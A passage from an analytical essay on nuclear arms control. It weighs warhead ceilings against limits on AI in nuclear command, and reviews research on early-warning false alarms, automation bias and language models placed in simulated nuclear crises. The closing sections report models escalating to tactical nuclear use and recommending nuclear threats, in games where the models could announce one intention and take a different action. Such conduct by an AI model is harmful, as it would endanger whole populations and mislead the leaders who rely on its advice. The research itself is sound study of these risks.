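A ban on AI-assisted counterforce would restrict something the United States already plans to do. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that threatening an opponent's nuclear forces is part of American nuclear strategy. He added that the United States might eventually need fewer nuclear weapons if conventional weapons could destroy mobile launchers. American officials could therefore present the technology as a way to reduce arsenals, although that would do little to reassure Chinese or North Korean officials.

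A government might also refuse because it wants to limit the damage if deterrence fails. Destroying half of North Korea's missiles before launch could save a great many lives, even without disarming the country. Any president would find it hard to tell voters that he had agreed not to look for those missiles. The benefit of restraint, a calmer opponent, is much harder to demonstrate.

The wider competition in AI makes agreement even less likely. Lonergan expects great powers to resist limits while they are unsure how much military advantage AI will bring. Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China, according to AsiaOne, while Beijing regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. China also has its own uses of AI to protect. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm research institute,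 found that AI already improves Chinese command, intelligence and surveillance.

A country that expected its lead in AI to bring decisive superiority would have the strongest motive to refuse restrictions. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning a race to human-level AI would let a state dominate its rivals. They also warn that rivals who expected to be dominated might start a war to prevent it. The leading state could therefore be attacked even if its technology never worked well enough to disarm its rivals.

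The stronger side may find a pledge not to attack NC3 easier to accept than limits on finding submarines or missile trucks. Su and colleagues note that AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons can also give technologically weaker states, including those without nuclear weapons, new ways to attack command systems. The United States depends on a large and complicated network, so it has something to lose if such attacks become normal. But it has long held an advantage in tracking submarines, and would give up far more than it gained by accepting limits there.

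## The case for limiting warheads instead

The size of a state's arsenal limits how many silos and mobile missile launchers it can attack in a disarming strike, however good its AI becomes at finding them. If deterrence fails anyway, the number of weapons fired will largely determine how many people die, whatever caused the war. On this view, governments should use their scarce negotiating effort to limit warheads and leave AI restrictions for later.

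Few specialists state the choice that starkly. Kimball wants both kinds of restraint, and in September 2026 he wrote for the Arms Control Association that governments can no longer deal with AI and the danger of nuclear war separately. But arms treaties take years to negotiate, so it matters which subject governments take up first.

### From SALT I to New START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences so that neither side would need extra missiles to get through them. Neither agreement limited warheads. Warhead limits came with the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which also required both countries to cut their long-range forces.

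| Agreement | In force | Limit on missiles and bombers | Limit on warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | 1,710 missile launchers for the United States, 2,358 for the Soviet Union; bombers not counted | None |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 each | 6,000 each |
| SORT | 2003–2011 | None | 1,700–2,200 deployed each, by the end of 2012 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed each; 800 including non-deployed launchers and bombers | 1,550 deployed each |

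The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) had fewer monitoring provisions than START I, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes. New START restored inspections and added the limit on non-deployed launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that limit was meant to prevent either country from "breaking out", or rapidly deploying more than the treaty allowed. No limit in the table covered stored warheads or short-range weapons, and New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

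According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the reasoning behind New START's limits was that the United States and Russia each already had enough weapons to hold the other at risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits the series of arms control treaties that includes New START with helping to shrink the world's stockpile from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The end of the Cold War also contributed, and in 1991 Washington and Moscow withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Still, no restriction on how states operate their forces has a comparable record.

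### How a ceiling can weaken the motive to strike first

An attacker normally aims two warheads at each silo because one might miss or fail. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo (an invented figure), one per silo would leave 80 of 400 silos standing, and two would leave 16.

Whether the attack pays then depends on how many warheads each missile carries, as the ratio m/k showed earlier. Subtracting the k warheads spent from the m destroyed gives the attacker's net gain:

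net gain = m − k

If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, it uses two warheads to destroy one when the missile inside is single-warhead, a net loss of one. When the missile carries ten, the attacker uses two to destroy ten, a net gain of eight.

The Soviet SS-18, a silo-based missile with ten warheads, was a missile of this kind. START I halved the force from 308 missiles to 154. By the formula, this reduced the potential net gain from an American first strike by 154 × 8 = 1,232 warheads. START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated all land-based intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads, so that attacking any silo would have meant a net loss for the attacker. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

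A badly chosen ceiling can have the opposite effect. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so the easiest way to expand within it was to put more warheads on each missile. The United States had started doing this in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. START I allowed an average of 3.75 warheads for each missile or bomber (6,000 ÷ 1,600), while New START allowed 2.2 (1,550 ÷ 700). Because these are only averages, a country could have complied with New START by putting all 1,550 warheads on 155 ten-warhead missiles, which an attacker could have destroyed with 310 warheads, two for each missile.

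A low ceiling also means that a first strike uses up a larger share of the attacker's arsenal. Hitting all 400 American silo missiles with two warheads each takes 800 warheads, which is 13 per cent of the START I limit and 52 per cent of the New START limit. Under the lower limit, the attacker would have far fewer warheads left to deter retaliation.

Each of these 400 missiles carries one warhead but can carry up to three, and no limit now prevents the United States from loading them fully. At present, Russia would use 800 warheads to destroy 400, a net loss of 400. If the missiles were fully loaded, the same 800 would destroy 1,200, a net gain of 400, without any improvement in Russian missiles. An American president would also have more to lose by waiting, and would depend more heavily on the warning system and any AI in it. Warhead limits can therefore reduce some of the pressure that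 makes errors in NC3 dangerous.

The formula leaves out submarines. After destroying every American silo, Russia would still face the roughly 970 warheads on American submarines, so no sane Russian leader would attack because of a favourable exchange ratio alone. The ratio matters more in a crisis where war already seems likely and commanders on both sides are asking what they would lose by waiting.

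### How deaths vary with the number of weapons

Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires, and the fires could lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to simulate wars of six sizes. The table gives rounded results for five of them.

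| Weapons used | Yield of each, in kilotons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The first four rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States that also involves their allies and China. The famine figures assume that international food trade stops.

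In every row, starvation kills far more people than the explosions do, and most of those who starve live in countries that took no part in the war. Starvation rises with the number of weapons, but not in proportion. Going from 100 to 250 small weapons more than triples the number of people without food. Going from 250 to 500 larger ones raises it by only a fifth, and a further, almost ninefold increase roughly doubles it. The increase slows partly because the attackers run out of densely built targets.

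The study is therefore much stronger evidence for very deep cuts than for restoring the old treaty limits. Under New START's limits, the two countries could still deploy 3,100 warheads between them, which is much closer to the number in the table's bottom row than to the number in the row above it. To reduce the number of people who would starve from five billion to 2.5 billion, they would have to go down to about 250 weapons each.

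Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to change the climate much. Robock and others answered that the simulated district contained too little to burn. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, got both results from the same models by varying the amount of fuel. The climate hardly responded to fires with one gram of fuel per square centimetre but cooled considerably with sixteen. In 2025 the US National Academies also found large uncertainties at each step between the explosions and the famine. But even if no soot reached the stratosphere, the direct deaths in the last row would be more than thirteen times those in the first.

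### Weighing a ceiling against a restriction on AI

A restriction on AI can only prevent wars that AI would have caused. A smaller arsenal limits the damage of a war that begins with a software error, a deliberate attack or a border clash that gets out of hand. In simplified form:

expected deaths = chance of a war × deaths if it happens

Suppose expected deaths from nuclear war are 100 units today. If AI in nuclear command and control accounts for a tenth of the probability of war and a restriction removes all of it, expected deaths fall to 90. If a treaty limiting warheads leaves the probability unchanged but lowers the deaths in any war by 30 per cent, they fall to 70. With both measures, they fall to 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. The restriction would reduce expected deaths more than the treaty only if AI accounted for over 30 per cent of the probability of war, and nobody knows the real share.

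The calculation overstates the treaty's benefit in one respect, because a ceiling does not save anyone in a war that uses fewer weapons than it permits. If North Korea fired a few missiles by mistake, the result would be the same whether the United States had 1,550 deployed warheads or 3,000, unless it retaliated with most of them. Ceilings help most in a full exchange between states with large arsenals.

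Reductions are also slow. The United States and Russia needed seven years after START I took effect to reach its limits, while a government can issue a pledge on AI in a day. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, points out that past treaties limited arsenals, not how states operated them. She sees the emphasis on human control as a modest but significant way into wider arms control with China. If she is right, a pledge on AI could come first without displacing a treaty. So far there is little sign that a pledge leads to a treaty, since the 2024 Lima statement has not brought China into talks on warhead numbers.

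### Ceilings between unequal arsenals

SALT I is the main precedent for unequal limits. The United States accepted a ceiling on launchers that allowed the Soviet Union 38 per cent more. It could accept this because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and a lead in multiple-warhead missiles, which gave it more than twice as many strategic warheads. Even so, many senators disliked the unequal ceilings. Congress approved the agreement but asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union, and SALT II and the START treaties set equal limits.

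China would therefore need some other advantage to make up for accepting a lower limit on warheads, and it is hard to see what that could be. Its many medium-range missiles are one candidate, but a large share of them are conventional, and the missiles cannot reach most of the United States.

Equal ceilings avoid the insult of unequal ones but allow a build-up. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would have allowed China to expand its deployed force more than 45-fold, from perhaps 34 warheads. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills every launcher it has. A voluntary promise by all three countries to stay below 700 might therefore be acceptable to Beijing, since it would not prevent anything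 China is likely to do. Washington would gain some assurance about the more distant future, though the think tank warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

The smaller state could lose more security from proportional cuts, even though they look fair. If the United States and China each halved their stockpiles, the United States would have 1,850 warheads and China 310, still a ratio of about six to one. But if an attacker can destroy each launcher with 95 per cent probability, the chance that none survives rises from about 0.6 per cent with 100 launchers to about 8 per cent with 50. Halving the attacker's arsenal might lower that 95 per cent too, but an attacker that started with sixteen warheads for every target would still have sixteen after both sides halved their forces, which is far more than it needs.

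Missile defences also stay the same size when arsenals shrink, so they can intercept a larger share of the remaining warheads. SALT I dealt with this by limiting defences and missiles together. Guerra writes that American work on missile defence since the end of the ABM Treaty prompted China to develop hypersonic gliders and multiple-warhead missiles. The additional warheads help China get through the defences, but they also make its silo-based missiles more valuable targets.

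A freeze at present levels would stop this competition but keep China's arsenal inferior. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball proposes one for all five recognised nuclear powers. They would stop increasing their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers and promise not to add warheads to those they already have. China would have to stop filling silos, and the United States and Russia would have to leave in storage the spare warheads they could otherwise soon deploy. China would probably give up more, because it is in the middle of a build-up and the other two have finished theirs.

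An agreement could also limit warheads while allowing a smaller state many launchers. If that state put only one warhead on each missile, an attacker would need a large number of warheads to destroy its force, because it would have to aim two at every silo, including empty ones that it could not distinguish from full ones. China might then feel secure with far fewer warheads than the United States. Washington would object that empty silos can be filled quickly, a danger that New START addressed by limiting non-deployed launchers.

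Counting allies' warheads makes limits even harder to set. The United States points to Russia and China, which together have 5,020 usable warheads against its own 3,700. Russia points to NATO, because Britain and France would give the alliance another 515 warheads even if Moscow and Washington agreed on equal ceilings. On 20 October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which was relaying the Russian broadcaster RT. France has said it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the total, so other governments would have to negotiate over a figure they could only estimate.

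### China's reasons for refusing

Chinese officials give the gap in arsenal size as their main reason for not joining three-way disarmament talks. They say the two largest nuclear powers have "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce their arsenals first, the European Council on Foreign Relations reports. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it unreasonable and unrealistic to ask China to join such talks, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026).

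The size of the gap depends on which warheads are counted. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) compares China's 600-plus warheads with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States, a ratio of about eight to one. Excluding retired weapons, the American stockpile is six times China's and the Russian one seven times. On either count, the Chinese argument is a reasonable objection to equal cuts. It is a weaker objection to a ceiling well above China's present force, and weaker still to holding talks at all.

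China's alternative is a promise by all five recognised nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons first. If everyone believed it, the promise would ease the fear of a disarming strike, which a ceiling on warheads cannot do for a state with few weapons. Critics call it unenforceable, and the United States would have to give up the option of using nuclear weapons to defend an ally against a conventional attack. Like a pledge on human control of AI, the promise would apply equally to arsenals of any size and could fail in the first minutes of a war before anyone had noticed a violation.

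Taiwan is a further obstacle, unrelated to the size of arsenals. American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China then declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Officials have met quietly alongside other gatherings in 2026, but to discuss American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

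President Trump has described a more specific Chinese demand. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks whether he will cut the American arsenal by 2,000. Nobody else has confirmed this. If the figure refers to usable warheads, the United States would keep 1,700, still 2.7 times China's present total, and China would have agreed to keep a smaller arsenal in return for a large American cut. Trump called such a cut "a hard thing to do for me", though he also said that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons.

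### After New START

New START had been failing for years before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. After that, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, little remained beyond good-faith commitments to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Russia seems to have mostly kept them. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the US government assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits, but suspected that Russia slightly exceeded them for parts of 2024.

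In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Reports of an informal arrangement appeared around the time the treaty expired. Lewis and Stein (2026) described it in *(Just Like) New START is Over* as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. If the deal existed, it would have run out in August. Kimball wrote that by December no negotiations had begun with either Russia or China.

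The United States has publicly described how it could expand its nuclear forces without treaty limits. Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* reported that, soon after the treaty expired, Air Force Global Strike Command said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its silo missiles and make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again. Of the 76 bombers, 30 carry only conventional weapons. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* adds that the navy could reopen four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, which would make room for up to 448 more warheads at eight per missile. The United States already has the warheads, with about 1,930 in storage and 1,770 deployed, according to Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian summary of an American estimate.

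Refitting the bombers would be the quickest and cheapest of these steps. Some silo missiles would need new hardware before they could release several warheads, so the change in the exchange ratio worked out above would take time. The extra submarine warheads would not affect that ratio, because an attacker cannot target submarines it cannot find.

Russia has so far chosen to stay within the old warhead limits, according to Il Giornale, but it too could exceed them. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States ignored Putin's offer and started adding warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia would therefore gain from a race in the short run, yet Moscow is the side that has pressed for talks. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control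 Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes Peskov as saying in late September that the talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time. Russia may prefer not to pay for a race while it is fighting in Ukraine.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for about 80 minutes and issued a joint declaration. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points. Three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the limits of the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announce a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

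The declaration does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command systems, and it sets no limits on warheads, launchers or anything else. Putin told reporters that the meeting had not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions, according to a Reuters report that ChinaTechNews.com republished.

Kimball considers the text useful but weaker than the statement the same three countries had already made with Britain and France in January 2022. That statement contained the same sentence about nuclear war, and in it the five also said they wanted to make progress on disarmament. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without any result on arms control, so another dialogue is not much of a concession.

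The more practical proposals around the summit concern communication. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi suggested regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. The European Council on Foreign Relations recommends that all three notify one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, but those two have none with each other. China has been unenthusiastic about a new agreement, though it gave the United States advance notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Like a restriction on AI, notification would make misinterpretation less likely without changing the balance of forces.

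China may have changed its position on talks about warhead numbers. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. Kang, reporting on the same day, wrote that China still insists on those cuts. The speech was short, so Xi may have left the condition out without withdrawing it. Chinese officials will have to clarify this if the promised dialogue ever turns to warheads.

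## Whether AI makes a mistaken launch more likely

The comparison with warhead limits assumed that AI accounts for some share of the risk of nuclear war. If that share is tiny, restricting AI in NC3 achieves little, and if AI makes attack warnings more reliable, restricting it could do harm. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that researchers lack the evidence to settle this because governments have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems. The existing evidence is indirect. Political scientists have measured how readily people accept advice from software, and several teams have put language models, the technology behind chatbots, into imaginary crises.

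### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose that each time a warning system checks for an attack, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that one is under way. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and when there is no attack, it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. These numbers are hypothetical, since governments keep the real ones secret. In ten million checks, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

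If AI cut the false alarms tenfold, to about 100, then about half of all alarms (99 of 199) would be real. Officers would have about 900 fewer occasions to mistake a false alarm for an attack, but a leader who launched in response to an alarm would still be wrong about half the time.

The table adds a crisis, in which an attack is a hundred times likelier, and a second sensor.

| Warning system | Share of alarms that are real, if the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000 | The same, if the chance is 1 in 1,000 |
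|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one false alarm per 10,000 checks | 9% | 91% |
| One sensor, one false alarm per 100,000 checks | 50% | 99% |
| Two independent sensors of the first kind, which must agree | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| The same two sensors, if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both | 50% | 99% |

The same alarm can be credible in a crisis but not in peacetime, because its credibility depends on how likely war was before it sounded. A leader who overestimated that likelihood a hundredfold would treat an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real as if the chance were 91 per cent, and better sensors would not correct that error. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) points out that AI may detect a launch well but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a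 threat.

Adding a second, independent sensor helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first, because both would raise a false alarm together only once in 100 million checks. But requiring them to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1 to 2 per cent, which a state with an insecure arsenal may find hard to accept. If even a tenth of the false alarms come from a shared cause, the second sensor helps no more than the tenfold improvement would. A trained model that merges both streams of data could become such a cause. Depp and Scharre propose running two algorithms trained on different data, but this would reduce the danger only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

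### What AI could improve

American contractors and officials are already trying to reduce false alarms. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or spot odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and look for connections that analysts might miss.

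These are sensible uses, although Agahi gives no figures for how well any of them work. Detecting broken sensors looks the most promising, because faulty equipment caused some of the best-known false alarms. Comparison with known missiles can mislead when a harmless rocket resembles one. The research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 looked like an American missile, so a close match might have made the officers more confident in their error.

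*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025), a cost-benefit article in the Texas National Security Review, is more sceptical. Lin sees possible benefits in maintenance, planning cruise missile flight paths before a war, combining sensor data and offering commanders options. He also thinks AI could resolve conflicting signals faster. But he points to November 1979, when a test scenario entered NORAD's live display, and argues that an AI system given all the early-warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A realistic exercise imitates the data of a real attack, so recognising it as an exercise requires information from outside those data.

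Whether he is right about 1979 depends on where the software would have got its data. A model that relied on NORAD's contaminated computer could not have detected the error, but one with direct feeds from the sensors might have detected it. A restriction could therefore distinguish between software that compares sources and software that replaces them with a single assessment.

Faster analysis might also give leaders more time to think. If software sorted the data in one minute instead of five, a president could have four more minutes. But a state whose warning system is currently too slow for launch on warning might find that AI makes the policy feasible, and adopt it. Its leader would then have only minutes to make a decision that could previously have waited until after the first explosions.

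For this reason, Lin argues that any judgment of AI in nuclear command must take into account the forces it serves. An error in warning software matters less to a state that can ride out an attack. Depp and Scharre also expect AI to make second-strike forces more resilient. If they are right, using AI this way may be safer than using it to improve early warning, since it would reduce the need to act on an alarm.

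### Whether people would catch the errors

Reducing the number of false alarms may not reduce the danger if people become worse at recognising those that remain. Suppose a system raises ten false alarms a year and officers fail to recognise one in 1,000. The chance of an unrecognised false alarm is then about 1 per cent a year. If AI cuts the alarms to one a year, but officers trust the improved system so much that they fail to recognise one in 100, the chance is still 1 per cent.

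Some evidence suggests that trust would grow in this way. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The review does not show that the increase would be close to tenfold.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on the subject, which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

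Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Participants were also more likely to change their answer if they had read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", which is presumably what warning officers would hear about any new system. However, the percentages include useful corrections as well as mistakes, so they are not error rates.

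Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) did measure errors in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent.

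Those percentages also include trials in which the advice was right. For a warning officer, it matters more how often people give in when the software is wrong. After adjusting for skill, age and other differences, Kahn and colleagues put this at about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. They think military education may explain the gap, but their design cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years later than the public, and were already better at the task in the practice rounds.

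The reported rate at which cadets rejected correct AI advice is probably too high. It is about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust, but it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should have been about 519 trials with AI advice. That is close to the study's total of 516, which suggests that these cadets were not excluded.

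Distrust of accurate software can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Officers who feared an attack might similarly override software that correctly showed none was under way.

A nuclear warning officer would be in a harder position than the cadets because he could not look at the missile himself. His task would be closer to the difficult rounds, in which the picture hid one of the identifying features and nobody could verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their error count. They also could not test errors of omission, in which people miss a threat because the software raises no alarm.

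Horowitz expects people to rely on a new technology too much at first out of enthusiasm, then too little after disappointment, until experience brings their trust in line with its actual performance. He adds that fear of AI's risks could make governments more careful from the start. But warning officers may be slow to learn how much to trust AI, because they can learn only from false alarms and other countries' missile tests, while participants in the experiments learned from immediate feedback in five practice rounds.

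Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that good judgement by individual officers would not help much if they were ordered to defer to the software. Nor would it help if the software relied on wrong information that nobody checked. Agahi blames this kind of failure for a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. That was an error in choosing targets, so it does not indicate how often a warning system would fail.

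### Language models in imaginary crises

Other studies examine the advice a leader might receive after a warning or during a war. Some conservatives in Washington want language models to contribute to that advice. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Peters (2026) recommends that the Pentagon use them to understand how conflicts escalate, but he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

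Early studies were discouraging. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in wargames and found that most of them escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says their study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say only that the models could be more aggressive, and point out that the game offered no nuclear options. The study therefore cannot show whether people would have been slower to use nuclear weapons, and the models it tested are now old. It is still valuable because the two newer studies include no comparison with experts.

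Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Flash (Google) and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

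The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. The game a model played against itself counts twice, once for each side, so each model has 14 results and 7 per cent is one result.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
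| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The column for tactical use may overstate how often the models fired anything, because it counts every action at that level or above, and some of the higher ones, such as threatening strategic strikes, don't involve firing. Even so, the models reached that level far more readily than any government has since 1945.

Nuclear moves usually failed to make an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included signals and threats, and after 18 per cent of actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

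GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Each deadline was a set number of turns before a territorial defeat became final, which is quite unlike having ten minutes to assess a radar signal.

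The game included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had the accident knew. At least one occurred in 86 per cent of games. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, as it had chosen a last nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, in one game. These accidents are the closest any of these studies comes to a mistaken launch, but Payne set their frequency in the rules, so the results cannot show how often real ones would happen.

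In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published a much larger test with a simpler task. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend what a named country should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

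The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of the escalation answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. None of the eight models recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model's five runs on the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

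The country affected the models' answers more than the wording did. With North Korea in the leading role, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. But if American staff used such a model to predict Kim Jong Un's next move, a stereotype in its training data could make a North Korean attack seem likelier than it was, a smaller version of the hundredfold error described above.

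### Playing a leader and advising one

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because each game gave the model repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

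The rest probably reflects the role the model was given and the rules of the game. A model playing a leader has a rival to beat and a position to defend, and its choice takes effect at once. Payne's scenarios also supplied reasons to escalate, such as a declining power that would lose its allies if it gave way. A model advising a leader instead produces text, which the leader can reject or compare with other advice. High rates of nuclear use in a game are therefore a poor estimate of how often an AI adviser would cause a launch.

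An AI adviser can do harm without recommending a launch, by leaving out an option or making a threat seem routine. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats so readily could help to normalise them. A person's freedom to refuse a recommendation also gives less protection against a mistaken launch if the software is their only source of information, as in the fully automated chain from sensor data to recommendation that Lin imagines.

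Neither study tested whether an adviser would tell the leader to wait and check, which is what matters most after a false alarm. In the benchmark, the models could not ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" added as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and across all topics they mostly proposed a listed option with conditions. The results also apply only to the versions tested, in English. Jensen and colleagues cite another study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

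### Where the evidence applies

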